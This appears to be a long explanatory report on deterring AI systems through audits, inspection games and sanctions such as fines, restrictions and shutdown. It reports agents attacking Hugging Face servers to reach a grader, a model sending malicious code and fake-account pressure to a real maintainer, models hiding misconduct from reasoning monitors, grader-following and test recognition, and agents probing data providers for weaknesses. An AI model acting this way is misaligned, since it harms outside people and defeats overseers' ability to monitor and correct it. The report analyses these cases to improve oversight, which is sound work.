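| Machine-readable, adjusted by a learning algorithm | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

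Updating the rules reduced harm, but many firms moved to the new limit. The learning algorithm did better, but it constantly changed the rules. The anti-gaming design kept the expected number of audits the same but varied them randomly, and it added a check on outcomes that triggered an intervention when a firm seemed to be causing harm. Most of the improvement came from the outcome check. Harm rose to 0.197 without it, but only to 0.179 without the random variation. With neither measure and a third more audits, harm was 0.196. However, firms faced interventions more than twice as often under the anti-gaming design as under fixed machine-readable rules.

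Higher penalties made open violation less common, but they did not stop firms from clustering at the legal limit. Machine-readable rules increased the share of firms at the limit by 4.5 percentage points when penalties were high and by 2.6 points when they were low. This is consistent with penalties pushing firms from open violation towards the limit, although the comparison rests on only 12 runs per setting.

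The vague rules produced slightly less harm than the best machine-readable design. That is a weak argument for vagueness, because He chose the cost and harm of each strategy instead of estimating them from real firms, and clear rules can also prevent accidental violations.

Predictable audits create a similar problem. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a party that files 12 half-yearly reports and overstates its results by five percentage points. An auditor compares some of the reports with the truth, allowing for statistical noise. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor detects the overstatement.

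| Audit design | Always overstates | Overstates only when no audit is due | Always overstates, from a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third report | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random reports, dates published | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third report, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Two audits, with more after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never | Never |

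When the auditor kept the four random audit dates secret, it caught every party. Detection took 1.3 rounds on average if the party always overstated, and 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates and reported honestly on the ones it guessed. The average audit rate was one in three whether or not the dates were public, but the deterrence formula can use that rate for π only if the party can't tell which acts the enforcer will examine. With published dates, π is 1 in some rounds and 0 in the rest, and the party can break the rule whenever π is 0.

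The remedies have drawbacks. A minimum sample size stops a party from using noisy data to avoid detection, but it also flags organisations that are genuinely small. Repeated audits make a false alarm more likely, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold slows detection. When a party reported the most favourable of several estimates, the correction raised the average detection time from 2.7 rounds to 4.2. Burnat and Davidson's benchmark assigns the parties no payoffs, so it can compare audit designs but cannot predict which forms of misreporting firms would choose.

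### Agents that expect a check

AI agents may misbehave because they expect scrutiny. In July 2026, 684 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Graber (2026) points out in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* that the agents could by then produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But according to the benchmark's published description, a judge would also assess how an agent had reached its answer, and many agents expected to fail that check. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

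Graber models the decision to attack as a comparison between the perceived hazard, η, and the benefit of being able to alter the record that the grader relies on. That benefit matters only if the grader checks. No agent attacks unless its confidence that there is a check exceeds

η / (η + *R*),

where *R* combines how far a single attacker and the whole group can alter the record. If η is 1 and *R* is 3, attacking can pay once an agent is more than 25% confident. Doubling the hazard raises this threshold to 40%. Putting the record almost out of reach, with *R* at 0.1, raises it to 91%. An enforcer could also prevent the attack by convincing agents that nobody checks their methods, but then nothing would discourage them from cheating on the tasks.

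The formula holds regardless of the agents' other traits, which is useful to an enforcer that knows little about them. However, it models a single incident, and Graber revised it after early versions failed to match the record. It also does not explain the few agents whose discoveries made the attack possible.

### Recognising a test

An agent that can tell when it is being tested has the easier option of behaving well only then. If it recognises a share *r* of tests and complies in all of them, the measured violation rate is (1 − *r*) times the rate in ordinary use. In an earlier example, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on a model's violation rate at about 1%. If the model recognised 80% of those runs as tests, only the other 60 are informative, and the bound rises to about 5%.

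The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

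Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. No one threatened the model with a sanction, so the replays don't test how it responds to a penalty.

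The team then put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so in 0–1% of runs. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising such tests.

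A model that believes the targets are fake can also look worse in a test than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said much the same while attacking a real person. A low rate can mislead too. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the rules or the harm, which is closer to incapacitation than to deterrence.

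Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured continuing. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's conduct, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look legitimate.

### Penalizing what a monitor reads

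A developer that finds bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may want to penalize them in training. The model can avoid the penalty if it stops misbehaving or if it only stops writing about it, and training rewards both equally. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues mentioned earlier, the model kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it, so any monitor that relied on the reasoning had a lower true-positive rate.

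Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this adaptation to restrictive deterrence. They also report Anthropic's finding that exposing reasoning to grading pressure "substantially damaged" monitors' ability to learn from it in one line of models. The comparison has limits, because an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights may not work like a thief who avoids the police. But the comparison still supports their advice that developers keep the signals they penalize separate from the signals they monitor.

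That separation sacrifices deterrence, because a monitor deters nobody if its findings never lead to a penalty. A developer could use the model's reasoning only to decide which runs to investigate, and penalize a run only if other evidence, such as an altered test file, confirms the violation. Training would still favour reasoning that avoids an investigation, but less strongly. A fine on a company does not directly train its model, but the company could respond by training the model to appear compliant.

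Training can also make a model's conduct depend on what it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

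| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on programming style, while their response to differences between other parties' preferences changed little. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

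The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so in one sense it is easy to deter. But it would pass an honesty test for the same reason, and its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grader, or one that rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues add that some models recognise tests of this tendency to follow the grader, and choose the user's preference because they expect the grader to reward it. Their method trains the belief about the grader into the model instead of stating it in the instructions, which should make the test harder to recognise. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results show what reinforcement learning can produce, but not how often released models behave this way.

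## Does a larger penalty help when the inspector also responds to incentives?

The models so far have mostly treated the audit rate π as fixed by the enforcer. But audits cost money, so an enforcer that rarely finds violations has a reason to run fewer audits. If a larger sanction makes violations rarer, the audit rate may therefore fall, which would cancel some or all of the sanction's effect.

### The inspection game

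In an inspection game, neither the party nor the enforcer sees the other's choice before making their own. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare it to a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open.

Agarwal and colleagues use the game to model an AI "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to send an answer for a full check. Five quantities determine the outcome:

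- *g* is the gain from a violation.
- *s* is the penalty gap, the difference between what the party receives after a bad verdict and what it receives after a good verdict or no audit.
- *r_catch* is the enforcer's reward for catching a violation.
- *r_audit* is the cost of an audit.
- *r_fp* is the additional cost to the enforcer of auditing a party that complied.

In the basic version, audits always reach the right verdict. Suppose *g* = 1, *s* = 4, *r_catch* = 4, *r_audit* = 1 and *r_fp* = 1. The payoffs below are relative to compliance without an audit.

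| | Enforcer audits | Enforcer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | Party −3, enforcer 3 | Party 1, enforcer 0 |
| Party complies | Party 0, enforcer −2 | Party 0, enforcer 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the party always violated, the enforcer would audit every time, so the party would start to comply. The enforcer would then find nothing, at a cost of 2 per audit, so it would stop auditing, and the party would go back to violating.

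The game does have a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If *c* is the compliance rate, the enforcer is indifferent about auditing when

(1 − *c*) × *r_catch* − *c* × *r_fp* − *r_audit* = 0,

which gives

*c* = (*r_catch* − *r_audit*) / (*r_catch* + *r_fp*).

The party is indifferent about violating when its gain equals the expected sanction, so

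π = *g* / *s*.

In the example, the party violates 40% of the time, and the enforcer audits 25% of acts. Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs.

### The penalty paradox

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 40% |
| Gain from violating doubled to 2 | 50% | 40% |
| Catch reward raised from 4 to 9 | 25% | 20% |

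Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits but does not change the number of violations. Rewarding the inspector more for catching violations does reduce them, because audits are then worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

The political scientist George Tsebelis stated the general conclusion in the title of his 1990 paper, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. The paper models crime as a game between criminals and the police. Earlier work had treated crime as a product of social conditions or as one person's calculation. Spengler notes in a paper on corruption that Tsebelis's argument limits Becker's result to settings where the chance of detection does not depend on anyone's strategy.

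A 40% violation rate can arise without any party randomizing. Suppose that the gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population. The parties with the largest gains violate, and the enforcer is indifferent when they make up 40% of the population. This happens when the expected sanction is 0.6, which requires an audit rate of 15% at a penalty of 4 and 7.5% at a penalty of 8. The earlier formula for the residual violation rate still holds, but π now falls whenever *s* rises.

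### Where the paradox fails

The mixed equilibrium exists only if the penalty exceeds the gain from a violation. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 0.9, everyone violates even though the enforcer audits every act. Raising the penalty to 1.1 cuts violations to 40%, with 91% of acts audited. Further increases reduce the share of acts audited but leave violations at 40%.

The paradox also depends on the enforcer's payoffs staying the same when the penalty rises. An agency that keeps the fines it collects earns more per catch when fines are larger. If the reward for a catch in the example doubles along with the penalty, the violation rate falls from 40% to 22%. Each additional audit may also cost the agency more than the last, because it uses its best staff and audits the easiest cases first. Suppose one more audit costs four times the audit rate, which is 1 when the rate is 25%. Doubling the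 penalty halves the audit rate and therefore this cost, so the enforcer keeps auditing until violations fall to 30%.

These complications are realistic. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, splits the payoffs into their components, rebuilds them from empirical studies, and similarly finds that harsher punishment may affect offending in the revised game. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) keeps the basic conflict but replaces the equilibrium analysis with evolutionary dynamics in finite populations, and argues that this removes the paradox.

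Real parties also might not reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is generally not stable for agents that adjust gradually, as trained models do. In simulations by Rauhut and Junker, agents that responded perfectly to their past experience produced large swings in both crime and inspection, and only the average rates were close to those predicted.

The paradox therefore does not reliably predict the exact effect of a penalty, but it does show a weakness in any plan to raise penalties without changing the enforcer's budget and rewards.

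### Laboratory inspection games

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction with 196 participants in Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, two participants could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay 5 points to check whether they had stolen. A thief gained 5 points, the victim lost 10, and an inspector who caught a thief received 10. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low fine and the other with the high fine, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the fine from the effect of experience.

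The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round averages in both experiments.

| Fine | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed | Thefts, predicted | Thefts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 83% | 48–64% | 50% | 54–72% |
| 25 points | 20% | 31–56% | 50% | 33–52% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, but by much less than the game predicts. The expected fine for a theft therefore still rose, from about 3–4 points to about 8–14, and thefts fell. Thieves did not respond fully either, since a third to a half of participants still stole under the high fine even though theft lost money on average.

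Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Their simulations matched the data best when about half the weight in each decision was random. The model fits one set of payoffs reasonably well, but that much randomness could mask other explanations, such as a dislike of stealing or of being fined.

The game also predicts that larger rewards for inspectors reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 participants and found that crime fell as predicted, but inspections increased. The game's prediction was half right in both experiments because people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponent's.

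In an experiment with 675 participants, enforcers chose more detection when the sanction was higher, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. They did so only in groups where a participant had deliberately chosen the sanction, not in those where a computer had drawn it at random. The experiment, reported in *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), let one participant in each group of three take about €9 intended for the German Red Cross. Another participant, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and a higher chance cost more.

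These enforcers were not paid for catching offenders, so the experiment does not test the equilibrium above. It suggests that a high sanction can signal that an offence matters, which may motivate enforcers who care about more than their pay. Only four groups deliberately chose the highest sanction, so there is little evidence about its effect.

Potential offenders saw the sanction but not the chance of detection, and on average their guesses about detection hardly changed with the sanction. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions and about a third expected less. They still took less as the sanction rose. If an enforcer increases both penalties and audits, the additional audits may therefore not add deterrence unless the enforcer makes them known.

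### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox arises because the enforcer hasn't committed to an audit rate in advance. If it can announce a rate and keep to it, any rate above 25% in the example makes violations unprofitable, and nobody violates. A larger penalty then helps, because doubling the penalty gap halves the rate the enforcer has to commit to.

Evaluation errors raise the required audit rate, because the sanction deters only in proportion to the detection gap. In the running example, where the gap is 0.683, the rate rises from 25% to about 37%. Agarwal and colleagues show that it rises further if parties sometimes do the opposite of what they intend, as when a model that tries to answer honestly makes a false statement. If this happens with probability ε, the effective gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε at 10%, the enforcer has to audit 46% of acts, which may be more than its reviewers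 can handle.

Errors can reduce violations when the enforcer has made no commitment. In this version of the model, the enforcer earns the catch reward for every finding of a violation, right or wrong. False alarms therefore make auditing more rewarding, and the equilibrium violation rate falls from 40% to 35%. If the catch reward rises above about 11.6, the enforcer profits from auditing even when everyone complies. It then audits everything and nobody violates, but it sanctions 16% of honest acts.

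A commitment to audit is hard to keep because, if everyone complies, every audit lowers the enforcer's payoff by 2 and finds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure in which a cheap auditor screens each answer and a more expensive judge reviews every answer it flags. The judge also reviews a fixed share of the unflagged answers, chosen at random after the solver and auditor have acted. Even if the auditor flags nothing, this random review can expose errors it missed, and both the solver and the auditor can then be penalized.

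Suppose that the auditor flags 60% of violations and 10% of compliant answers, and that the judge reviews a random 10% of the rest. The judge then sees 64% of violations and 19% of compliant answers. If the judge has the running example's error rates, a violation adds about 2 to the expected sanction, which is twice the gain from violating. If the auditor stops flagging, only the random review remains, and the added sanction falls to 0.27, far too little to deter violations. Random review at a low rate is a useful safeguard against a lazy auditor, but it does not replace a good one, and someone has to keep funding it even when it finds nothing.

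Committing to an audit rate helps only if the enforcer wants fewer violations. An enforcer that cares only about rewards for catching violations would rather commit to a rate of 24% than 26%. At 24% everyone violates and the enforcer earns 0.72 per act, while at 26% nobody violates and it loses 0.52 per act.

*Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) raises the possibility that paying inspectors more can backfire. This example shows one way this can happen. Suppose that each violation does the enforcer 2 units of harm. If the reward for a catch is 4, the enforcer prefers to promise a 26% audit rate, which prevents all violations. If the reward is 9, it prefers to audit 24% of acts and let everyone violate, because it then earns 1.92 per act from catches, almost enough to cover the harm. When the enforcer could not commit to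 an audit rate, the same increase in the reward halved violations.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their approach on language models that learn by trial and error, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Standard tests then established whether the program was correct. The solver committed a violation, which the paper calls a hallucination, when it submitted a wrong program instead of declining.

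Because the mixed equilibrium includes violations and is unstable, the researchers wanted to keep the two models near a better outcome, in which the solver is reliable and audits are rare. Fixed rewards cannot do this, so a controller changed the rewards during training. In each of 80 rounds, it chose one of eight sets of rewards. Some sets penalized caught errors more heavily, rewarded the auditor more for catching errors, or encouraged the solver to decline. The controller favoured sets that had recently scored well, on a scale from 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone to −1 for an undetected error.

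The comparison runs used the same number of training steps but kept the rewards fixed or trained only the solver.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the hallucination rate was 57% for the model trained with changing rewards and 84% for the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%.

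Partway through training in the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of the programs it saw. The rewards favored silence. The auditor lost 2 points for an unusable test, gained 1 for a catch, and lost nothing for explicitly declining to test a wrong program. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the silence to the inspection game, in which the auditor loses its incentive to check as the solver improves. That is only part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to the validation tasks were still wrong at the end.

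Much of the reduction in hallucinations came from the solver declining more often. It was more likely to decline tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the validation tasks it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every task. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer tasks than the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1, and it scored worse on the researchers' scale than the untrained model did.

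A solver can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining most tasks, but this makes it less useful. One solver was trained alone and received a small reward for declining. It declined 97.5% of the validation tasks and hallucinated on 1%, an extreme form of chilling.

Each main result also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference. The experiment gives some evidence that adjusting both sides' rewards can work better than keeping them fixed. It does not directly test the penalty paradox, because the researchers did not measure how auditing and errors change when only the penalty rises. Wrong programs are also usually honest mistakes, and a solver that deliberately hid its errors would be harder to audit.

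### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies an inspection game to a legal duty AI companies already have. Under European and Chinese privacy law, people can ask a company to delete their personal data. Deleting the stored records does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them. *Machine unlearning* changes the model to reduce that influence, but it usually makes the model less accurate, so the company would rather do less of it.

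The company chooses a level ε, where 0 means that it has removed the data's influence completely and larger values mean that more remains. The auditor cannot observe ε. It runs *m* statistical tests that try to distinguish the model from one that never saw the data, and it finds a violation if any test fails. The chance of this is

1 − ξ^*m* × e^(−*mε*),

where ξ is slightly below 1 and allows for false alarms. If ξ is 1, two tests detect a violation with a probability of 86% when ε is 1, but only 18% when ε is 0.1. A company that leaves only a little influence behind is therefore unlikely to be caught.

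The fine goes to the auditor, and a company that fails the audit must also complete the unlearning. Larger fines improve compliance in this game, unlike in the simple inspection game, but the effect soon levels off. In the simulations, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test. Each further step towards complete unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more than the last, so even a very large fine produces little more unlearning.

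The auditor may also run fewer tests when more people ask for deletion, even though compliance gets worse. More requests make unlearning costlier, so the company does less of it, which makes the violation easier to detect. If fines are high, the auditor can then save money on tests and still catch the company more often. With a fine of 30 times the cost of a test, this happens once requests cover more than 3.7% of the training data.

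Lin and colleagues suggest that this pattern fits China, which combines heavy fines with new rules that require fewer audits, while several European countries with milder enforcement have increased audits. This comparison is weak support for the model because the two regions differ in many other ways.

Announcing the number of tests in advance always leaves the auditor better off by its own measure, which combines compliance with fine revenue minus the cost of tests. Whether it also improves compliance depends, as in the simpler game, on what the enforcer values. If the auditor gives enough weight to its finances, it commits to fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company removes less of the data's influence. If it gives more weight to privacy, it commits to more tests, and compliance improves.

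The model assumes, optimistically, that the tests are as powerful as the theory allows and that their errors are independent, although repeated tests of one AI model probably share some errors. It also treats a company as in violation if it fails a single test, so with the simulations' value of 0.99 for ξ, 20 tests would flag 18% of companies that had removed the data's influence completely. Lin and colleagues calibrated the accuracy costs on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, so the simulations illustrate the direction of these effects better than their size in a large commercial system.

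## How do fines, restrictions and shutdown compare when applied to an AI system?

So far the sanction has been a number, *s*, that the enforcer chooses and the party loses, which is a fair simplification for a company. But an AI system's loss depends on the kind of sanction, and it is not always clear which system the enforcer should sanction.

### Many copies of one model

A developer can run many copies of a language model at once from the same weights. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that before the Hugging Face attack, roughly 1,200 agents drawn from one OpenAI research model shared a message board, although only some of them attacked. An enforcer could have sanctioned the copies that attacked, every copy on the board, or the weights they all shared. Switching off the attackers would have stopped the attack but been a weak penalty, because agents in an evaluation stop running when the evaluation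 ends anyway.

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, argue that it makes no sense to shut down one robot while others run the same code. They would destroy the code itself, shutting down every robot that runs it, unless the problem is a manufacturing defect limited to one robot or batch. Language-model agents need a similar exception, because copies with identical weights can have different instructions, tools and memory files. If one user's instructions caused a violation, deleting the weights would remove thousands of copies that had no part in it, and the user could give the same instructions to another model.

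Another difficulty is that an AI agent without memory that loses a privilege today has no record of the loss tomorrow. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) addresses this in its rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, much as volunteers maintain Wikipedia. The platform enforces every sanction, and agents and their operators can look up the rules and their own standing. For deterrence, access to the rules matters more than memory of past sanctions, because an agent can take into account a penalty it has never suffered.

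A developer can also relabel a sanctioned system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a "Model A" that returns as "Model A.1" with a 1% change to its parameters. Nobody has settled how large a change makes a new system. A sanction that covers only the exact model file is easy to escape. But if it covers every model derived from that file, the developer has less reason to fix the fault, because the repaired model would still be under sanction.

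### What each sanction takes away

Most entries in this table rest on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements.

| Sanction | Deterrent effect | Incapacitating effect | Cost of a mistake | Reversible? | Incentive to conceal or resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reward in training | Strong, but by changing the weights, not by threat | None directly | Useful conduct becomes rarer | By more training or an older copy | Favours violations that the grader misses |
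| Loss of funds | Only if the agent's goals need money | Some, if it can no longer buy computing power | Usually falls on the owner | Yes, by a refund | Move assets out of reach |
| Lower reputation | Only if the agent's goals need future work | Partial: fewer important tasks | Lost work until the score recovers | Yes, gradually | Return under a new name |
| Narrower permissions or tools | Moderate, if the tools serve its goals | Strong for acts that need those tools | Useful tasks it can no longer do | Yes, quickly | Find another route |
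| Exclusion from a network | Moderate, if the network serves its goals | Strong inside the network, none outside | All its work there | Yes, unless permanent | Return under a new name |
| Retraining | Only if its present goals matter to it | Removes the tendency, if it works | Other abilities may suffer | If the developer keeps the old weights | Appear not to need it |
| Shutdown | Strong if its goals require it to continue, otherwise none | Complete for every copy it reaches | Everything useful the system does | If the developer keeps the weights | Strongest: disable the switch or escape |

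Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) that provides some evidence on reward penalties. In the simulation, pricing algorithms for rival platforms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from an algorithm's learning signal whenever its price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost vanished when it was large. Because the penalty applied to high prices rather than collusion, it would also have punished a platform with a legitimate reason to charge more.

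The earlier doubt about whether money matters to AI systems applies to some systems more than others. A trading program already counts profit, as Lemley and Casey note, but a parole algorithm may minimize reoffending and a surgical robot may maximize successful operations. For those systems, someone has to convert the fine into the quantity the program optimizes.

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) work through the favourable case of a trading agent that maximizes its user's profit. Honest trading earns it 2 units. Manipulating the market earns 10 but carries a 20% chance of being detected and losing 2 in reputation, so it is worth 9.6 on average. A sanction of 100 on detection lowers this to −10.4, and the agent trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 would have been enough. The example omits mistaken sanctions, although Nerantzi and Sartor name them as a reason to keep penalties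 moderate. If the enforcer also sanctioned more than 2% of honest trades, a penalty of 100 would make honest trading unprofitable, and the agent would do better not to trade.

Confiscating only the profit from a violation is not enough to deter an AI system. Lemley and Casey think that losing every gain affects people psychologically in a way that it would not affect a program. A program that calculates profit would still commit violations unless the enforcer caught every one, because it keeps the gain whenever it is not caught.

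Reputation penalties are milder and easier to undo. Johnson scores an agent by the share of its judged actions that turned out well, and starts every agent with one good entry and one bad one. An agent with nine good entries and three bad ones has a score of 0.75. One more bad entry lowers it to 0.69, and three good ones then bring it back to 0.75. A single bad entry lowers a newcomer's score from 0.50 to 0.33. An agent with a score below 0.50 would gain by returning under a new name, so Johnson gives newcomers the smallest voting weight and no right to review others' work.

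Restrictions on tools suit AI systems particularly well because they work even on an agent with no memory and no interest in money. Idowu and colleagues list restrictions such as the loss of communication channels, shared memory and access to particular programs. Restrictions are also easy to reverse. If a finding of misconduct was wrong, a developer that made the test files read-only can undo the change in a minute. But an agent still pursuing its goal may look for another route. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents that probed public data providers for security weaknesses after ordinary requests for data had failed. They recommend giving agents a permitted way to stop, so a restricted agent should also be able to report that it cannot finish the task.

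Courts would find retraining hard to order. Lemley and Casey explain that American injunctions have to be specific, so a judge cannot just forbid a self-driving car to hit children. The order might instead require the car to stop whenever the chance that a pedestrian will enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%. Lemley and Casey would rather have courts specify a result and give the company time to achieve it and test the new code, since hasty changes can introduce new faults. Unlike most product remedies, retraining can reach robots that customers already own, through a software update. If a robot has kept learning since its release, Lemley and Casey recommend restoring an earlier version that worked and correcting that one, instead of patching behaviour that its designers may not understand.

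Lemley and Casey call destroying a system's code the "robot death penalty". Courts already order the killing of dogs that repeatedly attack people, and Lemley and Casey think courts could order the same for robots. But they want this to be rare, because a system's harmful and useful behaviour may come from the same learning, so destroying the code would destroy both. Destruction also takes property from owners who were not part of the case. Keeping an archived copy would make a mistake easier to correct, but it would also weaken the threat for any system that expected to be restored.

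### Shutdown for every violation

An enforcer that shuts systems down for every violation gives up marginal deterrence. Suppose a coding agent can pass a task by hard-coding an answer or, for a larger gain, by breaking into the grading server. Shutdown is a sanction of 5. The enforcer uses the running example's test at a threshold of 1 and normally examines half of all acts, so each unit of sanction reduces the expected gain from a violation by 0.34. Agent A would gain 2 from hard-coding and 3 from the break-in, and agent B would gain 1 and 1.5.

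| Sanction for hard-coding | Sanction for the break-in | Share of break-ins examined | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Half | Breaks in | Complies |
| 3 | 5 | Half | Breaks in | Complies |
| 2 | 5 | Half | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| 5 | 5 | All | Hard-codes | Complies |

When shutdown follows either violation, the expected sanction is 1.7 for both. Agent A profits from both, so it commits the one that pays more, which is also the more harmful. An agent that will violate anyway chooses the lesser violation only if

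extra gain from the worse violation < extra expected sanction for it.

With equal sanctions and equal scrutiny, the right-hand side is zero.

A sanction of 2 for hard-coding narrowly deters A from the break-in, but it makes hard-coding worthwhile for B, which the threat of shutdown had deterred. No sanction for hard-coding works for both systems, because it must be below about 2.1 to keep A from the break-in and above about 2.9 to keep B from hard-coding. In the last row, the enforcer avoids this conflict by examining every break-in. An enforcer that has already reached its largest penalty can therefore restore marginal deterrence by increasing its scrutiny of the worst violations. This is practical for a break-in, since a program can check every connection to one server, but harder for misconduct that could happen anywhere.

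Nerantzi and Sartor instead suggest an agent that treats the gravest crimes as absolutely forbidden and lesser ones as drawbacks to weigh against their benefits. Such an agent would not commit the worse violation merely because the penalty was the same.

### How mistaken shutdowns accumulate

An honest system loses one payment to a mistaken fine, but a mistaken shutdown ends everything it would have done later. The system faces the risk of shutdown again with each task. If the enforcer examines half of all tasks at a threshold of 1, an honest system has about an 8% chance of being shut down by mistake on each task and a 44% chance of surviving ten tasks. At a threshold of 2, its chance of surviving ten tasks is 89%.

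These mistakes also weaken its reason to comply, because a system that is likely to be shut down soon by mistake has less to lose if it is caught. Suppose each task is worth 1 to the system, and after each task there is a 1% chance that the developer retires the system for unrelated reasons. The last column gives the largest gain from a single violation that the threat of shutdown can deter.

| Threshold | Chance that an honest system avoids shutdown for ten tasks | Future tasks it can expect | Largest gain deterred |
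|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 44% | 11 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 47 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 99% | 93 | 7.3 |

The threshold that deters best is about 2.3 for shutdown, compared with 1 for a sanction of a fixed amount. A higher threshold leaves more violations unpunished, but it preserves the future that a violator stands to lose. An agent that will stop running after its current task has no such future, so shutdown does not deter it at any threshold.

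The risk to an honest model grows quickly if a flag against any one copy shuts down the whole model. If 100 copies each complete one task honestly, the model has a 32% chance of surviving at a threshold of 2, and almost no chance at a threshold of 1. Pooling the flags from all copies works better. At a threshold of 1, 100 honest tasks produce about 8 flags on average, while 100 dishonest ones produce about 42. A rule that shuts the model down at 20 flags would almost never shut down an honest model or miss one that always cheats. But a model that cheated on one task in ten would produce only about 11 flags and would usually avoid shutdown. Pooling also fails if a harmless habit triggers the test, because every copy shares that habit.

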